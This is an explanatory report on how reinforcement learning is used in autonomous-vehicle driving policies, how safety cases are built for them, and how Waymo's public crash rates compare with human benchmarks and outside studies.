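# The safety case for reinforcement-learned driving in autonomous vehicles

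## Driverless cars, learned driving policies and safety cases

A driverless car drives itself within set conditions, with nobody needed at the wheel. Engineers call the hardware and software that drive it the automated driving system (ADS). The driving policy is the part of the ADS that maps what the car perceives to what it does next, such as braking, holding the lane or pulling out around a parked van. Engineers used to write most of that policy by hand. Several companies now train part of it by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. It has also become good practice for a company to write a safety case before releasing a car. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for the roads it will use.

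Supporters expect driverless cars to cause fewer accidents and use less energy. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), the American robotaxi operator Waymo reported a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, after well over 100 million miles with no human at the wheel. The energy claim rests mostly on smoother driving. Stopping a 1,500-kilogram car from 50 km/h turns about 145 kilojoules of kinetic energy into heat, less whatever an electric car's motor recovers, so a policy that reacts early to a red light and coasts wastes less energy at each stop. People may travel more once nobody has to drive, which could cancel the saving.

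The accident claim combines three questions: whether the whole car is safer than a human driver, whether its learned policy is the reason, and whether anyone can show this before the company releases the car.

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Waymo's ten-fold figure describes a vehicle with cameras, lidar (laser ranging), radar, detailed maps and a separate checking layer. It is compatible with RL having contributed most of the gain, or none of it, or having done some harm that the rest of the car made up for. Tesla's figures have the same problem. *Article 39*, Tesla's dashboard of evidence for European approval of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) feature, reports major-collision rates 40 to 69% below those of manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But a human supervises all of those miles, and Tesla itself credits the result to the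 whole arrangement, including the driver's ability to take over. Crash rates also can't show that a car is safe before release, because they can only be measured once the cars have been driving for a while.

### Who is driving, and where

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Most of the argument about safety concerns Level 2 and Level 4. At Level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates while an attentive human watches the road and remains responsible; this is driver assistance, however impressive it looks from the passenger seat. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within its set conditions and has to reach a safe stop by itself if something breaks. (Level 3 sits between them: the driver may look away but must take over on request.)

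The automation level records how the maker has divided responsibility between driver and system, not how capable the software is. Tesla correctly makes this point in defending the Level 2 label on a system that handles city streets and roundabouts. But a supervising driver catches some of the policy's mistakes before they turn into crashes, so a good Level 2 record is weaker evidence about the policy than the same record would be at Level 4. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, goes further and calls the improvement of a driver-assistance system towards full autonomy a "false summit", because human supervisors smooth over odd situations without noticing. Waymo has an obvious commercial interest in this claim, but that doesn't invalidate the point about masked errors.

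The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain, which covers the places, roads, speeds and weather in which the system is meant to drive. A domain might be the surface streets of one city, below 70 km/h, with no snow. Every safety claim is relative to a domain, so a car that is very safe in dry Phoenix may be untested in Boston in January.

### From sensors to steering

The textbook driving system works in stages, each using the output of the one before. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van. Sensing and perception use camera, lidar and radar signals to identify the cyclist and the van, locate them, and measure the cyclist's speed. Prediction estimates what they will do, in this case that the cyclist will probably swing out. Planning chooses a path and a speed, so the car drops back. Control turns the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. The driving policy in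 this system is mostly the planning stage, along with whatever prediction it relies on.

Many newer systems have less distinct components. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, explained that the classical approach broke driving into components and largely engineered them by hand, whereas Wayve uses a single neural network to turn sensor input into motion. This is called end-to-end driving. Waymo has moved from many small models to a few large ones, but not to a single network. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Kendall thinks hybrids of rules and learning often combine the disadvantages of both, or just add cost.

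This dispute matters for safety cases. With separate modules, an engineer can make and test a claim about each one, for example that the perception system detects cyclists at 60 metres or that the planner leaves a metre and a half of room. With one network there may be no intermediate result to test, so the evidence has to come from the behaviour of the whole system. Companies that favour the end-to-end approach have partial remedies. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi operator whose policy goes straight from sensor data to driving action, trains its network to output a structured statement of intent with each action, such as slowing for a pedestrian who seems about to cross. In *The Evolution of Pony.ai’s World Model*, the company argues that this lets engineers tell a perception failure from a misjudged risk. It might, but only to the extent that the stated intent matches what caused the action,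 and that would need its own evidence.

### Reinforcement learning, with a parked van

RL treats driving as a loop. At each step *t* the car is in some state *s*ₜ: its own position and speed, the road, and everybody else on it. The policy, written π, picks an action *a*ₜ, say a steering angle and an amount of braking. The world moves on to a new state, and a formula called the reward function gives the step a score *r*ₜ. (Strictly, the policy never has the full state to work with, only what the sensors pick up, so a child behind the van is part of the state and no part of the input.) The training program looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

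G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

Suppose a car is stuck behind a delivery van on a two-lane street, and a bend ahead hides oncoming traffic. Each step lasts one second, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward is 1 for a second of progress, 0 for a second of waiting, and −100 for a collision, which ends the run. If the car pulls out at once and nothing is coming, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it waits three seconds for a clear view and then goes, the same rewards start three steps later, so its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. If pulling out at once has a probability *p* of ending in an immediate collision, the expected return is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*, which is higher than the return from waiting when *p* is below about 2.5%.

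Crashing once in forty attempts is terrible driving, but it is optimal under this reward function, and a training run that produced it would have worked perfectly. Lowering the break-even point to one in a million would require a collision penalty of about 2.7 million. Learning to avoid collisions would then be difficult, because trial and error has to produce a collision before it can learn from one, and at those odds it would do so about once in a million attempts.

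*Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026), the company's report of a talk by its head of AI research, Bo Xiao, describes conventional RL as quickly becoming expensive and inefficient given the near-infinite variety of traffic. Pony.ai's partial fix is a differentiable simulator, which lets a program compute how the outcome would change if the steering had been slightly different. This gives the training method a direction in which to adjust, in addition to the score for each attempt that ordinary RL provides. The company says this improves training efficiency by an order of magnitude, though it still uses conventional RL for complex situations that are hard to model explicitly.

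### Rules, copying and trial and error

A hand-written rule for the van might be to pull out only if the road ahead is visibly clear for 80 metres. Anyone can read that rule, and a tester can check whether the car obeys it. But a van may have its hazard lights on, a cyclist may already be overtaking, or the driver behind may start to pull out too. Each case needs another rule that must not conflict with the earlier ones.

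Imitation learning replaces rules with recordings of human driving. Training adjusts the policy until it assigns a high probability to whatever the human did in each recorded state. This requires no reward function and no crashes. Its weakness is that training compares the policy's actions with a recording and doesn't test what would have happened next. NVIDIA, a chip company that also makes driving software, notes that driving models combining vision, language and action mostly get this "open-loop" training. If such a policy drifts slightly towards the kerb, it reaches a state that careful drivers seldom recorded. It then has few examples to copy, and its errors can compound.

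Pony.ai objects to the goal of imitating human drivers as well as the method. *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model* argues that because a Level 4 car has no human to fall back on, the target should be driving well rather than driving like a person, and imitation is no longer enough. The argument has some merit, since copying human drivers is an odd way to beat them by a wide margin, although copying only good drivers at their best would already exclude drunk and drowsy driving. But imitation stays close to behaviour that other road users understand, whereas an RL policy can learn any behaviour the reward favours.

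Reinforcement learning for driving happens almost entirely in simulation, because a real car learning by trial and error could hit pedestrians. NVIDIA's *Teaching a Self-Driving Car to Follow a Lane in Under 20 Minutes* describes an exception from Wayve's early days, when the company's engineers taught a real car to follow a lane in that time. They used a small seven-layer network, with a safety driver's takeovers as the feedback. This works on a quiet lane, but anything harder requires training in closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change what happens next. Waymo compares a replay of recorded data to stepping into a video, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. A policy therefore can't learn from a replay whether another driver would have let it merge.

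The quality of the simulator therefore limits the quality of the policy. Pony.ai lists three things its training world must get right: the definition of good driving, the physics of the vehicles, and the way other people react. If any of these is wrong, the policy may adapt to a world that doesn't exist. Even Pony.ai, which sells the method, says such a policy may end up worse than one trained to imitate a large body of human driving. Training by RL therefore doesn't count in a policy's favor until somebody has checked the simulator.

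### What a safety case is

The term comes from the chemical industry. In 1989 British rules on major industrial accidents began to require a written report arguing that the operator of a site had dealt with its hazards. For driverless cars the reference point is UL 4600, a standard published in 2020. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, quote its definition, which requires a developer to argue methodically, and to back up with evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use in particular surroundings. Every such case has claims, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Here is an invented one in miniature:

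- Claim: within its operational design domain, the car gives way to pedestrians at marked crossings.
- Argument: the policy gave way at every type of crossing in the domain, in a simulator whose pedestrians behave enough like real ones for the result to carry over.
- Evidence: logs of 50,000 simulated crossings, and a study comparing the simulated pedestrians with filmed ones.

Most of the risk is in the middle line. Even when the logs are entirely accurate, the claim can be false, because real pedestrians may hesitate in ways the simulated ones never do. Wagner and Carlan write that safety arguments are usually inductive, meaning that true premises support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. A full case splits its top claim into sub-claims, and keeps splitting those until each one rests on some piece of evidence. In Wagner and Carlan's template, the top claim is that the autonomous driver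 is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain.

Two standards are often used to judge whether a driverless car is safe enough. Absence of unreasonable risk means that the remaining risk is acceptable to society. Positive risk balance means that the system causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. For example, a car could save many lives overall and still fail in a way that people would refuse to accept, such as regularly ignoring flagmen at roadworks.

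Wagner and Carlan want developers to demonstrate positive risk balance, but admit that this is hard to do before release because the relevant data (deaths, crashes, traffic violations, near hits) only accumulate once the fleet is driving. They instead propose an approach called positive trust balance, in which the developer uses testing, rigorous engineering, a sound safety culture and a commitment to monitor the fleet as grounds for predicting that the risk will be low enough. If monitoring contradicts the prediction, the developer repairs the system or the argument, and may have to ground the fleet in the meantime. This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but it means that the public is relying on a prediction when the cars are released.

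Learned policies also complicate the safety case because they keep changing. A new round of RL can alter behaviour everywhere at once, including at the crossings that last month's logs covered. Wagner and Carlan argue that the developer must update and review the safety case after each safety-relevant change. A company that frequently retrains its policy must therefore update and review its case frequently too, or show why the old evidence still applies.

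### Where reinforcement learning sits in cars now on the road

Waymo says it adapts one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, to three jobs. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor data that respond to the Driver's actions, and the Critic grades the driving and identifies faults. RL takes place inside the Simulator, where Waymo says the Driver receives rewards or penalties for its actions. A slower loop starts with records of the fleet's driving on real roads. The Critic flags poor driving in those records, engineers generate better alternatives as training data, and the Simulator tests the outcome. Waymo releases the new version only after its safety process has confirmed the absence of unreasonable risk.

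The large "teacher" models in this loop are too big for an onboard computer, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, a step known as distillation. Waymo doesn't specify whether it applies RL to the teacher, the student or both. If it applies RL only to the teacher, the car runs a copy of an RL-trained policy, and test results for the teacher apply to the student only to the extent that it reproduces the teacher's behaviour.

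The Critic may also not be independent enough of the Driver to serve as what Waymo presents it as, the safeguard against a Driver that evaluates itself. The Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so a gap in that model could cause the Driver to miss a hazard, the Simulator to generate it rarely and the Critic to overlook the Driver's mistake. Waymo has a separate onboard layer that validates each planned trajectory, and this layer also draws on RL techniques.

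Pony.ai makes the strongest claim for RL in driverless service. It says it has been building its training system, PonyWorld, since 2020 and that the system is in production. The reward function is also learned, because the company believes hand-written rules cannot define good driving. The company may well be right, but the safety case then has to account for one more learned component.

RL has reached ordinary buyers through assisted driving. The Chinese supplier Momenta was selling systems built on imitation learning when Shanghai Municipal Government's *Six major carmakers signed up to Momenta technology* (2025) announced an RL-based successor, R6, for the second half of that year. Momenta (2026) calls R6 the first RL model in China to reach mass production on an end-to-end architecture. By April 2026, Momenta had announced that R6's successor, R7, which practises inside a learned simulation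 of the world, was also in mass production. More than 800,000 vehicles carry some Momenta system, but the share running R6 or R7 is not public.

Tesla has disclosed its training methods in fragments. Its release notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), from April 2026, list an upgrade to "the Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training. According to the text in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, Tesla improved the handling of small animals by training on harder examples and adding rewards for proactive safety, and worked on complicated traffic lights using difficult cases from its fleet. The word "stage" suggests that the policy learns first by some other method and then by RL. In *Article 39*, Tesla describes the same product to European regulators as a network that learns to imitate high-quality, safe human driving. Both descriptions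 can be true of one system, but a regulator who had only the second would have no reason to ask about the reward function.

NVIDIA supplies driving models and development tools to other companies. It finished training its open model Alpamayo 2 Super, which has roughly 30 billion parameters, with a round of RL. Carmakers can use this model as a teacher in the cloud and distil smaller models from it for their vehicles. According to NVIDIA, its AlpaGym tool lets developers define a reward function and train a policy in simulation on the consequences of the policy's own actions. None of this shows that a given car with NVIDIA software runs an RL-trained policy. NVIDIA's announcement of its Level 2 system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA describes an end-to-end learned stack alongside a classical safety stack, but does not mention RL.

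Kendall told Sequoia Capital that, besides the lane-following car, Wayve had a 2018 system that trained a policy by RL in a tiny learned simulator. He said the simulator's much larger successor, GAIA, simulates several cameras at once. Wayve's investors expect its software in passenger cars from 2027, starting with hands-off driver assistance, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. The early experiments don't establish how much RL has gone into that product.

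All these companies withhold the information a safety assessor would most want. Their accounts do not include the reward function of any car now on the road. This matters because, as in the parked van example, the size of the collision penalty relative to a second of progress determines how much risk the policy will accept. The companies also do not compare on-road crash rates for the same car with and without its RL training, which would show whether the learned policy is responsible for any safety gains. In its notes, Tesla promises improvements "in a wide variety of driving scenarios" but gives no figures. Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations when it announced a new generative simulator in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

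Research models are more open, though not fully. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which accompanies a small driving policy released with its complete training recipe, notes that the weights of driving models have traditionally been closed. It adds that NVIDIA released the weights of the first Alpamayo model without its training recipe or its 80,000 hours of driving data. NVIDIA now lists open training recipes among its Alpamayo tools. An outside researcher can download one of these teacher models and test it at length, but the distilled policy in a customer's car is a different network, and the carmaker decides who can test it.

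## Crash records from driverless cars on public roads

Most of what the public knows about how often driverless cars crash comes from Waymo. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as crash counts, and Waymo is the only major American robotaxi operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*.

Waymo's newest figures, published on 24 September 2026, show that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads. The cars' rate is 82% lower, which means about 180 injury crashes where the human rate predicts a little over 1,000.

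Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, against an expected 58, a reduction of 95%. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report in time, so the count could be slightly low, but even with six crashes the reduction would be about 90%. There are still too few miles to judge deaths on their own.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
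|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's rate varies little between cities, but the human benchmark varies more than threefold, so the benchmark accounts for most of the differences between cities in the last column.

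Adding the latest 50 million miles also barely changed the results. The previous update, which Waymo (2026) published in June, covered 220 million miles and showed reductions of 94% for serious injuries and 82% for all injuries.

The reductions differ a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes against an expected 72, and 7 with pedestrians against 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them the Waymo is probably the car in front. Consistent with this, the Waymo's own airbags didn't go off in about five out of six crashes where any airbag did.

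### How researchers build a human benchmark

The Waymo data in this comparison come from crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required from companies with automated vehicles since 2021, under its Standing General Order. For most of that time, companies had to report even crashes that left only a scratch. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as one mile per hour. Human drivers don't call the police about such minor crashes, so comparing all crashes would not be meaningful, and Waymo focuses on those that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

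To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo counts crashed vehicles in state police records and divides by official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Counting vehicles rather than crashes changes the rate considerably. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The fair comparison for a driverless fleet is 3.3, because the fleet's own record counts each of its vehicles that crashes. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

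Police records also omit 32% of injury crashes, by NHTSA's estimate. To correct for this, Waymo divides its benchmark for all injuries by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It does not apply this correction to its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Without the correction, the benchmark for all injuries would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and the 82% reduction would fall to about 74%. The correction is reasonable, though Waymo admits that a national estimate may not be accurate for every city where it drives.

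The next adjustment concerns where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers split their miles equally between a quiet district with 1 crash per million miles and a dense one with 4. The city average is 2.5. A robotaxi that does 80% of its miles in the dense district should be compared with 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. Waymo does this with map cells of about half a square mile:

benchmark = Σ (share of the fleet's miles in cell *i*) × (human crash rate in cell *i*)

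Waymo (2025) reported in its release notes that, using data to July 2024, the reweighting raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes.

Time of day matters too, but the official mileage estimates are annual averages and can't be split by hour. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo used commercial traffic data instead in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. They found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., at two to six times the average depending on the day and the kind of crash. Waymo's fleet drives about four times the average driver's share of overnight miles, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Humans who drove where and when the fleet drove would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths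 over 127 million miles.

That is the right comparison for estimating what happens when a robotaxi replaces the cars on the road at 2 a.m. But many of those cars have drunk drivers, so the adjustment raises the benchmark crash rate partly by including people who drive badly. This makes the comparison much less useful for judging whether the robotaxi drives as well as a careful person.

The comparison ignores fault for both Waymo and human drivers. If a distracted driver runs into a Waymo waiting at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo, as it would for a human driver. This avoids arguments about blame, but the count includes only vehicles that made contact in a crash, because police data work that way. A badly trained driving policy might make a Waymo stop suddenly and cause two other drivers to swerve into each other, and that crash would not appear in Waymo's rate.

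These choices matter most for minor crashes. Waymo (2023) warned that human drivers' rates of property-damage crashes varied considerably between data sources, even within one city. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for some damage-only crashes but not for others, such as those where the automated car struck something. No database of human crashes sets its thresholds this way, and Waymo has stopped comparing its total crash count with a human one.

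### The IIHS recount

All of the benchmark figures above come from the company that makes the car. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to exclude the automated cars' crashes that a human would never have reported, rather than estimate the crashes that humans fail to report.

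The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company with driverless or nearly driverless cars. Many were duplicates; for example, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise had both reported each Cruise crash. Removing these left 977 incidents. The researchers then discarded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or weren't crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more had no usable description, which left 736.

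The researchers read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding. An airbag deployment counted as a yes. A person who complained of pain but then left the scene usually counted as a no. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the cases where no two agreed. They classified 80 crashes as yes, 79 as maybe and 577 as no, and counted the maybes with the yeses, which raised the automated cars' crash count.

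Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles in the period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where the rate was based on two crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower overall, close to the company's own figure.

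The result depends on how the researchers judged, from short descriptions, which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. The sample held 372 driverless Waymo crashes. Counting all of them would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, far above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers judged would definitely have been reported would give 0.5, or 88% below it. Waymo would match the human rate at about 203 crashes. The conclusion would therefore be wrong only if an ordinary driver would have reported some 140 of the 308 crashes that the researchers rejected, which is hard to believe.

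A subtler worry is that the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to extract facts from the same federal accounts and checked the answers against separately coded fields. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model, reading the operator's account, agreed in only 7. Human readers may be harder to influence, though they also relied on the companies' text. Teoh and colleagues could check their verdicts against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 16% of the crashes marked "no" and 68% of those marked "yes".

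Teoh and colleagues also broke the rates down by type of crash. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they did human-driven cars. Crashes with cyclists were slightly more frequent than for human drivers, but there were only three. In Waymo's much larger current dataset, its cars have 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers do.

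### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted third-party liability claims, which are demands for payment that other people make against the insurer of the car they blame. This third source of evidence requires neither police reports nor a judgement about what people would have reported. Of these studies, this one comes closest to taking fault into account.

Waymo reports that over the first 3.8 million miles, property-damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of a second study, covering 25.3 million miles, as 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. The second study also included a comparison with human drivers in cars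 from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids. The police data don't easily allow this comparison. The reductions were nearly the same, at 86% and 90%.

So newer cars don't fully explain Waymo's advantage. But insurance claims are an imperfect measure. People may be quicker to claim against a rich technology company than against a neighbour, which would make Waymo look worse than it is. Insurers' records are also private, so outsiders can't redo the count as they can with federal reports. And the 25.3 million miles are less than a tenth of what the fleet has now driven.

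### Why San Francisco gives two such different answers

IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 35% below the human rate, while Waymo found it was 90% below. Both calculated their figures from Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so the gap must come from something other than those data.

Much of the gap between the 35% and 90% reductions comes from the kind of crash counted. The 35% covers all crashes a person might report to the police, while the 90% covers only those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues also report injury crash rates for San Francisco, which were 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for humans, a reduction of 76%. Counting only injury crashes therefore closes most of the gap without changing the benchmark.

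This is probably because California police records leave out many damage-only crashes, which Waymo gives as its reason for no longer showing police-reported crashes on its website. The IIHS figures fit this explanation, with injury crashes making up 53% of the human total in San Francisco, 43% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. San Francisco's high share more likely reflects unrecorded minor crashes than a greater tendency for crashes there to injure people. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reports, $300 against California's $1,000, accounts for some of the contrast with Phoenix. The missing crashes make human drivers look safer than they are, which makes Waymo's lead look smaller.

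The remaining step, from 76% to 90%, involves different benchmarks. The table below compares Waymo's benchmark with human injury rates from IIHS, adjusted with the underreporting correction that Waymo uses.

| City | Teoh and colleagues, human injury crashes per million miles | The same, divided by 0.68 | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
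| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two benchmarks agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, perhaps partly by luck, since they cover different years and Waymo also reweights by location. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times IIHS's after the correction, most likely because of geography. IIHS used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's cars mostly stayed within the city during the study period. Waymo's method gives most weight to the dense areas where its cars usually drive. IIHS also warns that the official mileage for San Francisco jumped in 2024, possibly because of a data error.

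Waymo's benchmark is closer in principle to the right one for a car that drives mainly in the city. But a factor of 3.6 is a large adjustment to rest on a reweighting model, and San Francisco strongly affects the overall result because it accounts for 30% of the driverless miles and 54% of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. Without San Francisco, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 73% instead of 82%. The broad conclusion still holds, but the 82% figure should be treated as approximate.

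### Average drivers, slow streets and empty cars

Some critics accept the crash figures but argue that the average human driver is too low a standard. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this complaint in its title. The average includes people who are drunk, asleep or texting, so these critics see beating it as no great achievement. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet safe, and that it is also legitimate to ask how well a human *could* drive.

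Waymo replies that its comparison measures how its cars change the present level of risk, not how they compare with attentive drivers, and that nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers drive. It has instead tested its system in simulation against a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. Waymo (2022) reported that the system did better, though the company built both the system and the driver model. On public roads, if careful drivers had injury crashes at half the average rate, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% below theirs.

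Professional drivers would be another sensible benchmark, but Waymo says there are no public data on them across a wide range of outcomes. For San Francisco, though, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber's mileage from the California Public Utilities Commission to compare Uber's crashes per mile with those of Waymo and Cruise. Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles to the commission.

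The two benchmarks also don't match Waymo's cars with human drivers by speed limit. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Slow streets may well have more collisions per mile than wide, fast ones, which have long gaps between junctions, but those collisions do less harm. The mismatch could therefore hide some of Waymo's advantage in total crashes and exaggerate its advantage in serious ones. Settling this would require mileage broken down by speed limit.

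Waymo has too few driverless freeway miles for a comparison, so its figures and the IIHS figures both cover only surface streets, which is a serious limitation. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) quotes the state's motor vehicle department as calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban doesn't contradict Waymo's excellent record on city streets, because the two concern different operational design domains.

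Driverless crashes injure someone less often than human ones partly because robotaxis, unlike human-driven cars, often have nobody inside. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS count, 31 involved an empty car. Jang estimated the size of this effect using crashes above a fixed level of severity from all companies. Somebody was hurt in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but in 44% of the driverless ones where the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between the human and driverless injury rates.

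Waymo's answer is that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes are down by 82% as well. This is a strong reply about crash avoidance, but it doesn't address how much of the driving was useful travel. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's 121 million miles in California over 18 months carried no passenger. If the same were true everywhere, the fleet would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger on board. That is still roughly 64% below the human benchmark, but a smaller reduction than when empty miles are counted.

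Finally, critics point out that Waymo employees wrote the main papers, chose the benchmarks and decide when to change the method. But the papers were peer-reviewed, the crash reports are federal records, and anyone can download Waymo's mileage and repeat the calculations. In its release notes, Waymo thanks two outsiders whose questions led to corrections. The IIHS study checks the crash counts and the benchmark, but not the mileage, which only Waymo can measure. Teoh and Kidd had also earlier written a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers. None of this suggests that the figures are false, but a regulator who wanted to rely on them could reasonably ask to audit the odometers.

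### Fleets that don't publish their mileage

Crash counts are available for companies other than Waymo, but crash rates are not. The IIHS sample includes 53 crashes of cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, of which 10 were possibly reportable to the police. That share, 19%, is almost the same as Waymo's, but it doesn't show how safe Zoox's cars are without the number of miles they drove. Ten crashes in one million miles would be very bad, while ten in twenty million would be very good. Cruise had 50 such crashes before it shut down, and its crash rate is also unknown.

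Raw crash counts can be badly misleading. Land Line reports that Waymo cars had been in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 by mid-November, but Waymo also does most of the driverless driving there. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that a count not adjusted for exposure reflects both how a system behaves and how much, and where, it drives.

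Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period covered by the IIHS data, and its collision rates for supervised driving don't show how often its cars crash without a driver. This evidence doesn't cover the Chinese fleets either, since the American reporting order doesn't apply to crashes in China. Pony.ai and its competitors may have good records, but the American studies provide no evidence either way.

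The mix of crash types can be compared without the mileage data that crash rates require. Jang compared 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 23% and 46% of the human share, depending on which crashes are counted. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was between 19% and 56%. In the more severe rear-end collisions, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. Excluding the dominant operator gave a similar ratio for automated cars, though from few crashes. These comparisons are useful evidence of where driverless cars differ from human drivers, but they don't show how often driverless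 cars crash.

IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo supports more rigorous reporting and the industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation has stalled in Congress.

### What the record says about the learned policy

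The crash record is good evidence that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the surface streets where the cars have driven. But like Waymo's ten-fold figure, these rates reflect the whole car and the remote staff it can ask for help, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Some of the benefit must come from traits that any competent automated system would have. The car doesn't drink or look at a phone, and Waymo designs it to keep to the speed limit.

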